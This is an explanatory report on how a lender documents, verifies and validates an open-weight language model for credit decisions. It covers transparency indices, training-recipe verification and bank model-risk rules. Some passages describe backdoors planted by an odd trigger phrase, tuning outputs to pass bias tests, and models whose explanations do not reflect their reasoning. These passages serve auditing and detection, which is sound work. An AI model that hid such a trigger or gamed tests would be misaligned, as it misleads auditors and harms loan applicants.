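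Developers' warnings about limits tend to be general. A model card may state that the model sometimes invents facts or performs worse in less common languages. The lender has to find out how these limits affect its own work, for example how often the model misreads a payslip in Maltese. A developer's bias benchmark might measure whether the model links certain jobs with men, but the lender needs refusal rates for groups among its applicants. If the lender finds that the model treated applicants from one region worse than their finances justified, it could look for an explanation in how the released training data describes that region.

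### Changes and human oversight

The lender knows its own changes best, so its record should identify the exact version of the base model, the 40,000 applications, the number of passes through them and the training settings. It should also include the standing instructions that accompany each application and any compression of the weights to fit cheaper hardware, since either can change the recommendations.

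A complete record of fine-tuning does not make up for a poor record of the base model. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on fully open search agents, gives the example of DR Tulu, a model for long research tasks. Its developers published their training pipeline but started from an open-weight model whose pretraining data and recipe are not fully available. The paper therefore doesn't count DR Tulu as fully open. If the lender built on Qwen 3, it would have the same gap in its records, even if it documented its own work perfectly.

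A training recipe can't supply any of the documentation on human oversight, because that depends on the lender's staff and procedures, which the model's developer knows nothing about. The lender must state who reviews the model's recommendations, what information the reviewer sees, and when the reviewer can overrule the model.

### Datasheets and model cards

Researchers designed standard forms for much of this paperwork years before the AI Act. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. A datasheet answers set questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, labelling, suitable uses and maintenance. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, which was meant to report a model's test results separately for different groups of people. Annex IV of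 the AI Act requires much the same information in the lender's file.

Both forms covered purposes as well as facts, but they suited the narrower models of the time. One of Mitchell and colleagues' examples was a classifier that detects smiles in photographs. Its card could list a few uses and give error rates by age and gender. A general-purpose language model has too many uses to list briefly, so its card tends to describe them only in general terms.

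A 2024 study by Liang and colleagues of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face found that only 44.2% of models there had a card, and that the cards mostly failed to follow established guidelines on structure and content (cited in Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*).

### What the largest developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a group of mainly US academics has published since 2023, is the most detailed survey of company disclosures. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these indicators, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and compute, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers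 compiled the information on the other six. They scored one flagship model for each company. These included Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 4, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, and Meta's score halved. Scores from the two years aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies. But some companies did withdraw information they had once published. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

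Wan and colleagues found that developers of open flagship models were more transparent on average than the others, but the open developers' scores varied widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. These figures put the average at about 50 for the five open developers and about 35 for the remaining eight companies. The three open developers whose models are most widely used were therefore, as a group, less transparent than the average closed company. If the lender picks a popular open-weight model because it expects better documentation, it may well not get it.

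None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. The index also gives little credit for explanations. Under its definitions, a developer has to state a purpose for only two of the 34 indicators on resources, one on synthetic data and one on data processing, so it could leave out every other reason and still score highly in that part.

Wan and colleagues did not score Ai2 or the Swiss AI Initiative. The European Open Source AI Index includes both, because it covers any model whose provider claims some form of openness. One of its criteria is whether the provider has comprehensively documented the data and made it available, assessed separately for the base model and the version that people use. In its list of 27 August 2026, which appears to run from most to least open, Apertus is second, Olmo fourth and Qwen sixth from the bottom. The index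 lists Qwen's base model as "unspecified", so the lender would struggle even to say which base model its downloaded model was built on.

Artificial Analysis gave the Olmo family 89 and NVIDIA's Nemotron family 67 in its own index. NVIDIA published long technical reports, model-building software and some of its training datasets. Nemotron might be a reasonable compromise for a lender that finds Olmo too weak.

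### How developers fill in the EU's data summary

The duty to publish a training-data summary applies to open-source models too, so the summary is the one document that can be used to compare open and closed models directly.

Blankvoort and colleagues turned the template into 242 questions, each testing one quality of the summary. The transparency grade covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and the usefulness grade covers accessibility and comprehension. One evaluator marked each answer as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), and a second checked the marks. Important questions counted for more in the grades.

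A search in January 2026, five months after the duty to publish summaries took effect, found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. It found four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
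| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

The Apertus team filled in every field and marked those that did not apply, but lost a few points for irrelevant detail. In the Phi-4 document, the answer to a question about public data was "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", and the section on user data was missing. Microsoft may not have meant the document as its official summary.

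These scores measure how well a developer filled in the form, which is only loosely related to how much a reader learns. Bria AI trained its image model entirely on licensed data, and the template asks relatively little about such data, so a short document earned a high score. The method also does not compare a summary with the actual training data, so verifying a developer's account requires a different kind of check.

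Two of the summaries are for models built on earlier models, which raises a problem that the lender shares. SpeakLeash, a Polish open-source project, built Bielik by fine-tuning a Mistral model, and Hugging Face's summary for SmolLM3 didn't describe the earlier model it was built on. Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure what the law requires when nobody has published a summary for the base model. A company that significantly modifies a model has to document only the modification, so the summaries for a series of modified models can all be correct and still leave out most of the training data.

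The figures have changed since January. The AI Accountability Lab's website *GPAI Training Transparency*, which continues the study, now links to 80 summaries, and the researchers have graded 64 of them. They could not find summaries for another 46 models that, according to a preliminary analysis, need one.

Small developers of open models still get most of the best grades. One summary from the French company Pleias got the top grade, A+, for both transparency and usefulness. Apertus has an A for transparency, although the summary for version 1.5 got only a B+. Among the large companies, releasing the weights seems to make little difference. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 and OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra both got a C+ for transparency, while Gemma 4 got a C for usefulness and GPT-6 Astra got a D+.

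IBM's record shows the risk of relying on any single index. IBM scored 95 out of 100 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index for Granite 3.3, the highest score in the index's history, but the AI Accountability Lab could not find an EU summary for Granite 4.0 H, 4.1 or 4.2. A lender considering Granite should look for the documents for the exact version it plans to use.

### Does the label "open" win undeserved exemptions?

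Critics object that developers call their models open to gain goodwill and lighter regulation while disclosing little. Some of these labels are clearly misleading. Proton, the Swiss encrypted-email company, described its assistant Lumo as open source, but the European Open Source AI Index judged that nothing about Lumo was open and called it the least open "open" assistant it had listed. OpenUK's *AI Openness* (2026), a report by a British industry body, states that Meta's Llama 2 was "never open source". Governments have begun to work on the vocabulary. According to EOLE's *Open source in the AI age*, a discussion page for a European legal conference, G7 digital ministers approved a text on "shared language" for AI openness in May 2026.

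The AI Act's exemption depends on the licence and on what the developer publishes, so a misleading label alone is not enough to qualify. A developer can meet those conditions honestly and still publish almost nothing about its data, which is a better criticism of the exemption than the one about labels.

Defenders of the exemption reply that openness itself brings scrutiny. Blankvoort suggests that lawmakers may have expected outsiders who adapt an open model to examine it themselves. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which open-weight developers were more transparent on average, but warns that releasing weights doesn't guarantee transparency. The index's 2025 scores support that warning. Outsiders also can't find out where the data came from by examining the weights.

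The obvious remedy is to require open developers to disclose more about their data. Some object that this would expose them to lawsuits that closed developers avoid, since a copyright holder can search a public dataset but not a secret one. The risk is real. The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a small non-profit, after finding one of his pictures in its dataset. He lost in the Hamburg regional court in 2024, but LAION still had to defend itself. Authors who sued Meta in 2023 relied on Meta's paper on the first Llama model, which listed a collection of pirated books among the model's training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), also think that developers became more secretive partly to escape liability.

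But secrecy only partly protects closed developers. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled a copyright case for $1.5 billion. The small developers with the best summaries have lowered their risk by choosing data whose use they can defend, as the Apertus team did by honoring opt-outs. That choice excludes some useful text, which may partly explain why fully open models lag behind.

The risk of lawsuits is therefore a better argument for equal enforcement than for less disclosure. The developers that list their datasets precisely are mostly small at present, and they give claimants more information to use in a lawsuit than the mostly large developers that answer in generalities. Blankvoort and colleagues want the AI Office to pursue blatant failures, especially by the largest companies, without harming small developers that act in good faith. According to the AI Accountability Lab,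 the AI Office is now investigating compliance with the summary requirement.

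## Can an outsider check that the published recipe produced the published weights?

A training recipe is the developer's own account of what it did, and an outsider can't tell whether it is true just by reading it. The developer might have left out a dataset it had no right to use, or trained on the questions of a test whose score it later reported. Someone with access to the training cluster might have planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. In the lender's case, an odd phrase in an application could make the model recommend approval. Methods for checking a recipe differ greatly in cost and in how small a falsehood they can catch.

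### Retraining from scratch

The obvious check is to follow the recipe and compare the result with the published weights. Only a fully open model allows this, since the auditor needs the data and the code. The lender's base model took about 1.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain. If one chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, repeating the pretraining would take

$$\frac{1.15 \times 10^{24}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 3600} \approx 800{,}000\ \text{chip-hours}$$

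or about $1.6 million at $2 an hour. This is an optimistic figure for pretraining alone. Ai2's whole sequence for Olmo 3 came to $2.75 million at the same price. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government that audited this way would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

Even retraining a model exactly as the recipe describes would give slightly different weights. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision and round after nearly every operation, so the order of a sum affects its result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down each time. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Training consists largely of long sums, and a chip splits each one among thousands of parallel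 units, so the order of addition depends on the hardware.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists further reasons why rerunning a recipe can produce different weights. Some chips round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, while others round twice. Some treat numbers very close to zero as exactly zero. The same random seed, the starting number from which software generates its "random" choices, leads to different choices on Nvidia and Apple chips. Ordinary data-loading software changes the order of the texts when the number of chips changes. Most training software has a deterministic mode, but this guarantees the same result only on the same machine with the same software, and an outside auditor often has a different machine.

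The problem is worse in the lower-precision number formats that developers are starting to use. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) split a Qwen model with 8 billion weights across four chips instead of two and changed nothing else. This changed 18 times as many of the model's predicted tokens in a 4-bit format as in the common 16-bit format.

An auditor who follows the recipe and gets different weights therefore can't tell whether harmless rounding or a small amount of undisclosed training data caused the difference. Comparing the two models' behavior would reveal large discrepancies, but probably not a backdoor whose trigger the auditor doesn't know.

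### Replaying parts of the run

It is much cheaper to repeat short stretches of training, and rounding differences have less time to build up. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, developed this method mainly to settle disputes over who trained a model. A proof-of-learning is a record which shows that someone carried out the computation leading to a set of weights. The trainer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and notes the settings and the data used in each step. It also records a hash of the data, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the data change. The verifier then works through the record:

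1. It tests whether the initial weights look like random draws of the kind the trainer described.
2. It measures how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next.
3. It takes the segments with the largest moves, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, and repeats the training steps on the recorded data.
4. It accepts a segment if the result lands within a set distance of the next checkpoint.

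The set distance allows for differences in hardware and software. The verifier checks the largest changes in the weights first because a forger who joins unrelated checkpoints tends to leave a jump between them. If training began from another model's weights, that model needs its own proof. A complete proof for the lender's fine-tuned model must also include one for the base model, which only the base model's developer could supply.

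For a replay, the checkpoints also have to contain the state of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights (Xia, Xu and Wang, *ReplayAudit*, 2026). The usual optimizer keeps two running averages for every weight. At four bytes each, these would increase a checkpoint of the lender's base model from 64 to 320 gigabytes, and 1,000 checkpoints would take up 320 terabytes.

Choi and colleagues set a stricter goal called proof-of-training-data, which is any procedure that lets a trainer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. A proof-of-learning only has to defeat forgers who use less computation than honest training requires, but a developer with a dataset to hide may be willing to use more. Choi and colleagues therefore require the trainer to derive the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the data, from hashes of the whole dataset. If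 the trainer later alters even one character of the data, the order changes completely and no longer fits the checkpoints.

They also found a test that needs no retraining. A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and the effect then fades. For a text d and a checkpoint W, the verifier calculates

$$M(d, W) = \bar{L}(W) - L(d, W)$$

where L(d, W) is the model's prediction error on d and L̄(W) is its average error on texts held out of training. If the trainer reported a segment honestly, M jumps at the checkpoint that follows it. If the trainer invented the checkpoint or skipped much of the data, the jump is missing or smaller. With 1% of the data as a sample, the new tests cost about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. Choi and colleagues tried them mostly on a model with 124 million weights, and also on published checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion.

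This test can't reveal undeclared texts, because the verifier doesn't have them. To find those, it has to replay segments, and it can afford only a sample. If k of N segments are false and the verifier replays s of them at random, its chance of hitting at least one false segment is

$$P = 1 - \binom{N-k}{s} \Big/ \binom{N}{s}$$

Suppose the base model's training record has 1,000 segments and 100 are false. An auditor who replays 20 segments at random has about an 88% chance of finding at least one false segment, or roughly 1 − 0.9²⁰. This would cost about $32,000, which is 2% of the cost of retraining. Replaying 44 segments raises the chance to about 99%. But if only one segment is false, replaying 20 has a 2% chance of finding it, and the auditor would need to replay 900 to reach 90%.

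Sampling is therefore a good way to catch a developer that used a large undisclosed dataset throughout training, but it can easily miss a backdoor, which Donaghy and colleagues say takes only a few data points. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods miss small additions and so can't yet detect backdoors or copyright violations.

The trainer must also be unable to change its record after learning which segments the verifier will replay. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer first publishes a hash that commits it to its checkpoints. The verifier then chooses the segments using a number that nobody could have known earlier, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. Publishing all checkpoints and data beforehand commits a developer in much the same way.

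Xia and colleagues tested whether an auditor could do better by concentrating on steps with unusual changes in the error or the weights. They planted 15 steps with a wrong step size in three runs, and the most unusual 15% of steps included nine of them. When they planted 15 skipped updates instead, the most unusual 15% included only one. In timed audits of a smaller model, the method cut the time by 49% and 67% in two tests with wrong step sizes, but took 38% longer for skipped updates. An auditor rarely knows which kind of cheating to expect, so they still need random checks.

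A forger can still keep each segment within the permitted distance and let small deviations add up. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists resistance to forgery and scaling to today's largest models as unsolved problems for proof-of-learning. The seed method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, which is part of post-training for many models, because the model generates the data during training and nobody can hash it in advance.

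### Training that repeats bit for bit

If a replay gave exactly the same numbers, the verifier would not need to allow for any deviation. Gensyn trained OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights, so that anyone can repeat any of its 80,957 pretraining steps exactly on an Nvidia chip, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor. Gensyn's software does additions in a fixed order, follows one rounding convention, and calculates each random number directly from the seed and a position in the sequence. Training used 400 billion tokens and took 29.5 days on 48 chips. Gensyn released the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. A single machine could not reasonably replay the whole run, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check different steps.

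Training this way cost about five times as much as well-optimised ordinary training. For the lender's base model, that would mean about $8 million instead of $1.6 million. OPEN-1B is also weak, averaging 50.1 on ten standard tests against 61.5 for Ai2's similar-sized OLMo 2 1B, which trained on ten times as many tokens. The library that performs the exact arithmetic is proprietary, which conflicts with the project's aim of removing the need for trust. A valid hash alone also doesn't show that the computation behind it was correct, as Xia and colleagues note. Donaghy and colleagues write that a single final hash "definitively proves" that they trained the model as declared, but it can do so only once people have replayed all the steps.

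CertiSum requires much less computation. It makes the sums exact, so the order of addition no longer matters. Four-bit numbers have so few digits that the chip can usually add up their products without rounding. The software checks whether it can, and switches to slower exact arithmetic where the check fails or would rarely succeed. Rhyner and colleagues trained the Qwen model for 200 steps on AMD chips and again on Nvidia chips, and got identical weights. However, 200 steps is a tiny part of a full pretraining run, and the method works only with one 4-bit format, so it can't help with models already trained in other formats.

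ReplayAudit is for clients that pay a contractor to fine-tune a model. Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 fine-tuning steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, using the same type of chip and the same software as the original run. In one trial, they planted two false reports and a skipped update in a record of 100 steps. The auditor selected ten steps at random and found a false report when it checked the eighth of them. By then it had replayed 34 steps, because each check has to start from an earlier checkpoint. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training.

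The lender will find the base model harder to verify than its own fine-tuning, which hardly needs sampling. The fine-tuning took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which at the rate assumed above is 16 chip-hours, or $32. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, an auditor with the loan applications and the same type of chip could repeat all of it, provided the lender trained in deterministic mode and kept the data, their order, the settings and the software version.

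An auditor may also want to rerun one applicant's case after the model is in use and get the same recommendation. Servers process several requests together, and the size of the batch can change how the chip adds numbers, and therefore the output. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, removed this effect and got identical output from an 8-billion-weight model in 1,000 runs. The fix reduced the amount of text the system could process by about 61.5%, and another team later reduced the loss to about 34%. The lender would have to accept this loss on every application, because using the fix only during the audit might not reproduce the original calculation.

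### Certificates, secure chips and cryptographic proofs

In the methods above, the auditor sees the data and the weights. A developer that wants to keep its data private needs another kind of evidence.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, wrote software that runs alongside training and adds a signed entry to a record at every update. Each entry contains a small fingerprint of the weights, designed to reveal changes to even a few of them between updates. The software also replays a random 1% of updates. In tests, it caught nearly all attempts to add, remove or swap data in amounts large enough to poison a model. The verifier only has to check the record, which is much less work than retraining. However, Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't tamper with the disguised program that signs the entries, even though it runs on the trainer's own machines, where a dishonest developer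 would have plenty of opportunity to try. The record also has to be made during training, so the method can't be used to check models that already exist.

Hardware attestation relies on the chip manufacturer. A protected area of the processor runs a program and signs a statement identifying that program, using a key that the chip's owner can't extract. Xia and colleagues describe AFTUNE, a 2026 system that combines such protected areas with replays of sampled steps. The auditor has to trust that the protected area is secure.

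A zero-knowledge proof requires the least trust. It proves mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing anything else about private inputs such as the data and weights. However, proving a whole training run is far too slow. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. Proving OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps would take about 2.3 years, even if a language model's steps took no longer to prove than VGG-11's. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes proofs of training as feasible only for "useful, albeit limited, models".

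Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving a test result. The developer commits to its weights, the auditor chooses the test questions, and the developer proves what the model scored. The proof would be valuable for a closed model, but an auditor can run the test directly on an open-weight model. In both cases, the score doesn't show how the developer trained the model.

None of these demonstrations reaches the 32 billion weights of the lender's model.

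| System | What a successful check shows | Largest model | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-training-data tests | the trainer used most of the declared data | 1 billion weights | 1.3% of training compute, plus replays |
| OPEN-1B | the replayed steps are exactly as declared | 1.61 billion, full pretraining | about 5 times the training cost |
| CertiSum | nothing alone, but it allows exact replay on another maker's chips | 8 billion for the match across makers, 14 billion for the cost | 11.8–77.3% more training time |
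| ReplayAudit | the sampled fine-tuning steps match the record | 14 billion | 13.4–49.9% more training time at 7 billion |
| Training Witnesses | no sizeable undeclared data, if the signing program is intact | 2 billion | up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| zkLLMPoT | the score of a fixed set of weights on chosen questions | 13 billion | 131 seconds per proof, for the main operations |

### Testing whether one model descends from another

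An outsider can test whether two models began from separate random weights using only their current weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents statistical tests for this. The units inside a network can change places without affecting what it computes, so if two models have separate origins, there is no reason for the 500th unit in one to resemble the 500th unit in the other. The test compares the actual resemblance with the resemblance after many random reorderings of the units. The result is a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close between unrelated models.

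The tests identified every related pair among the 210 pairs formed by 21 open-weight models. They still worked when one model had been fine-tuned for a long time. Another version works on deliberately disguised weights and altered architectures, and can find which parts of a model came from elsewhere.

The lender could use such a test to confirm that a downloaded model descends from the base model named in its documentation, or to expose a developer that claimed to have trained from scratch but had started from someone else's weights. The test requires the weights of the suspected ancestor, so it can't be run against the unreleased base version of Qwen 3 32B. It also detects only inherited weights. If Olmo 3 started from its own random weights, the test wouldn't identify it as related to Qwen, even though its post-training data includes Qwen's answers.

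### What a verified recipe is worth to a regulator

A successful check shows that certain claims in the file are true, not that the model is good. If the pretraining data contained little about people with irregular incomes, an exact replay would reproduce any resulting weakness. Xia and colleagues similarly caution that passing an audit in their system shows that the checked steps agree with the record, but does not verify the rest of the training or the quality of the final model.

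A replay also cannot check some claims in the file, such as whether the developer had permission to use a text or why it chose a filter. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification of training "hollow" without credible claims about the data. It uses records of origin to establish which datasets were eligible for use, and proofs to establish which data the trainer used.

Regulators don't appear to require such proof yet. The documentation rules in the AI Act and California's AB 2013 call for descriptions of training, but not for evidence that the described process produced the weights. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, a research paper, suggests that proofs of training could be useful under the AI Act. The European Commission could perhaps use its existing powers over model providers to ask for checkpoints and replay a few segments of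 training. The lender can already state in its file the basis for each claim, for instance that an auditor repeated the fine-tuning, that a lineage test confirmed the base model, and that the lender relied on the developer's word for the pretraining recipe.

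## How is an open-weight model validated for a regulated use?

Validation examines whether a model is good at its task, such as assessing loans, which even a fully verified training recipe wouldn't show. Banks have the most developed validation practice because they relied on statistical models long before language models existed. They call it model risk management, and it addresses both the danger that a model is wrong and the danger that people use a sound model for something it doesn't suit.

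*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7, gives the fullest description of the method. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued it in 2011 and replaced it in April 2026 with a new text that keeps its main ideas.

### What a bank validation covers

A validator examines a model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design suits its purpose and whether evidence supports the choices behind it. With a conventional scorecard, the validator can check each variable. If ten years at the same address adds 15 points, the validator can ask why and test the scorecard without that variable. The lender's model has no list of variables to check. Its validator can examine the lender's own choices, such as the fine-tuning data and the label, but has to rely on the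 published recipe to assess the base model's design, hardly any of which was chosen with lending in mind.

Sensitivity analysis can partly make up for this. The validator changes an input slightly and checks that the output changes by a reasonable amount. For example, the lender could reword the applicants' written explanations in 1,000 applications without changing any facts, then run the applications again. If 40 recommendations change, the model is responding to how people write. The lender could also remove the explanations to see how much they contribute beyond the figures.

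Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened. The strictest version is back-testing, which uses data from a period not used to develop the model. The lender might fine-tune on applications from 2019 to 2022 and test on those from 2023. The 2011 guidance doesn't accept the easier method of holding out a random tenth of the earlier applications as a substitute, presumably because the held-out cases come from the same economic conditions as the rest.

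For lending, a useful measure is how well the model ranks borrowers:

$$\text{AUC} = P\,(s_{\text{repaid}} > s_{\text{defaulted}})$$

where s is the model's score for a borrower. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen borrower who repaid got a higher score than a randomly chosen one who defaulted. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A bare "approve" or "refuse" is too coarse for this, but anyone with the weights can read off the probability that the model gave to "approve" and use it as the score.

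Back-testing is harder with a language model than with a scorecard. If the base model's training text runs to 2025, it may include news of an employer that collapsed in 2023, and the model could then seem to predict defaults that nobody could have predicted at the time. The cleanest test would use only loans made after the last date in the pretraining data, but a lender that judges loans by two years of repayments would have to wait two years for the results. The test would also leave out refused applicants, because they have no repayment records. Some lenders approve a small random share of the applicants they would otherwise refuse, to see whether they repay, and accept the losses.

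Monitoring continues the tests after launch, because applicants and the economy change even though a downloaded model stays the same until the lender changes it. The 2011 guidance recommends early-warning measures for models whose results take years to arrive, so the lender could track how many new borrowers miss a payment in their first three months. It could also keep running its old scorecard as a benchmark and investigate cases where the two give different results. The guidance treats overrides, in which staff reverse the model's output, as a sign that the model has limits. If loan officers overrule many recommendations and their own decisions turn out better, the model probably needs rework.

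Validation requires someone willing and able to find fault with the model. The guidance calls this "effective challenge" and says it depends on the validators' incentives, competence and influence. Validators generally should not have built the model or have a stake in its approval. They need to understand the technique and the lending business, and to have enough authority to get the model changed or rejected. Developers may do some of the testing if an independent person reviews it critically. The base-model developer's published scores don't count as effective challenge, because the developer is not independent.

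### US rules since April 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The OCC published it as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models.

The new text is much less demanding. The 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year, while the new one leaves the timing to the bank. It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also notes that for some models, interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind the design. Those methods would suit a language model well, but a footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk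 Management*, the text attached to the letter, excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own) as "novel and rapidly evolving".

The lender's system appears to fall under that exclusion because it is a language model that writes its recommendations. It would be less clear whether the exclusion applied if the lender replaced the model's last layer with one that outputs only the probability of default. The system would then generate no text, and the guidance does apply to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. The agencies haven't said whether the guidance covers a language model modified in this way.

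The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. Banks are to use their own risk management to decide on suitable controls for tools outside the guidance. An opinion piece in American Banker argues that the agencies were right to remove a framework that didn't fit language models but wrong not to replace it, because examiners will still ask how a bank tests these models. It also notes that the US Government Accountability Office found SR 11-7 to be a rule in practice, although the agencies had called it guidance.

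The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is misleading because the OCC, following a recent executive order, uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The lender's mid-sized language model would count as super intelligence.

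Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, which is for examiners and creates no new expectations or enforceable standards. The first use the framework names is credit decisions, and its sixteen components include testing, documentation, data governance and independent challenge. The OCC suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, the decisions delegated to it and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple program that can move money may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos.

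Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists explainability and provenance (where the model and its data came from) among the factors a bank may consider when assessing risk, along with reversibility, financial impact and data sensitivity. Explainability matters in lending partly because lenders must give refused applicants reasons. According to the same summary, some model risk management principles "may be instructive" for these systems if adapted to features such as non-determinism (the same input can produce different outputs). A bank preparing for an examiner's questions would therefore do well to keep using the 2011 methods, even though no federal guidance now calls for applying them to a language model.

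State supervisors, who oversee about 79% of US banks, have gone further. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners in September 2026. The playbook covers the generative systems that federal guidance leaves out (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026). By November, state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision for both banks and nonbank financial companies (PYMNTS, *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process*, 2026). If the lender isn't a bank, state examiners probably matter more to it than the OCC does.

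Other countries have taken different approaches. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy CRA, describes them as "increasingly divergent". In Canada, for example, the banking supervisor, OSFI, published Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect in May 2027. The guideline explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods in its definition of a model, so a Canadian bank could not exclude a language model from model risk management.

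### What an auditor can do with each kind of access

Validators and outside auditors can run only the tests that their access to the model allows. Many companies use a model through an API, which lets them send inputs to the developer's servers and receive outputs. The table compares API access with having the weights alone and having both the weights and the training recipe.

| Task | API | Weights | Weights plus recipe |
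|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the version | only while the developer keeps it available | yes, by storing a copy | yes |
| Rerun an old decision | approximately, if the version still exists | yes, with the same software, hardware and settings | yes, on the same conditions |
| Test on private data | only by sending the data to the developer | yes, in house | yes |
| Test the model without its filters | rarely | yes | yes |
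| Inspect the internals | no, at most some output probabilities | yes | yes, and compare checkpoints if released |
| Check whether test questions were in the training data | indirect signs only | indirect signs only | yes, if the developer also released the data |

Having the weights is the biggest improvement for the lender. With an API, the developer might retire a version six months after the lender validated it, and the lender could no longer reproduce a disputed refusal. Some private hosting contracts reduce these problems, but the lender would still depend on the developer to honour them.

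The recipe is less useful for this job because leaked test questions are mainly a problem for public tests. The lender's loan files were never public, so the pretraining data is unlikely to contain them. The recipe helps more with finding out how recent the training text is, which affects the back-test.

### Are tests of the outputs enough?

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that rigorous audits need more than black-box access, in which auditors see only outputs. They describe two other kinds: white-box access to the weights and internal calculations, and "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

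One problem is that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. They have to guess which ones matter, so they easily miss failures that ordinary test sets don't contain, including backdoors. With the weights, they can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output and use this to search for inputs that cause a failure. For example, they could search for a string of characters that makes the lender's model approve a hopeless application. Such strings often look like gibberish, so a person would be unlikely to think of them.

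Casper and colleagues also warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the flaw, they add. Outputs also reveal little about why a system failed. When a language model is asked to justify a decision, its explanation tends not to reflect how it reached that decision. Inspecting the model's internals may work better, although they describe many of the methods as imperfect.

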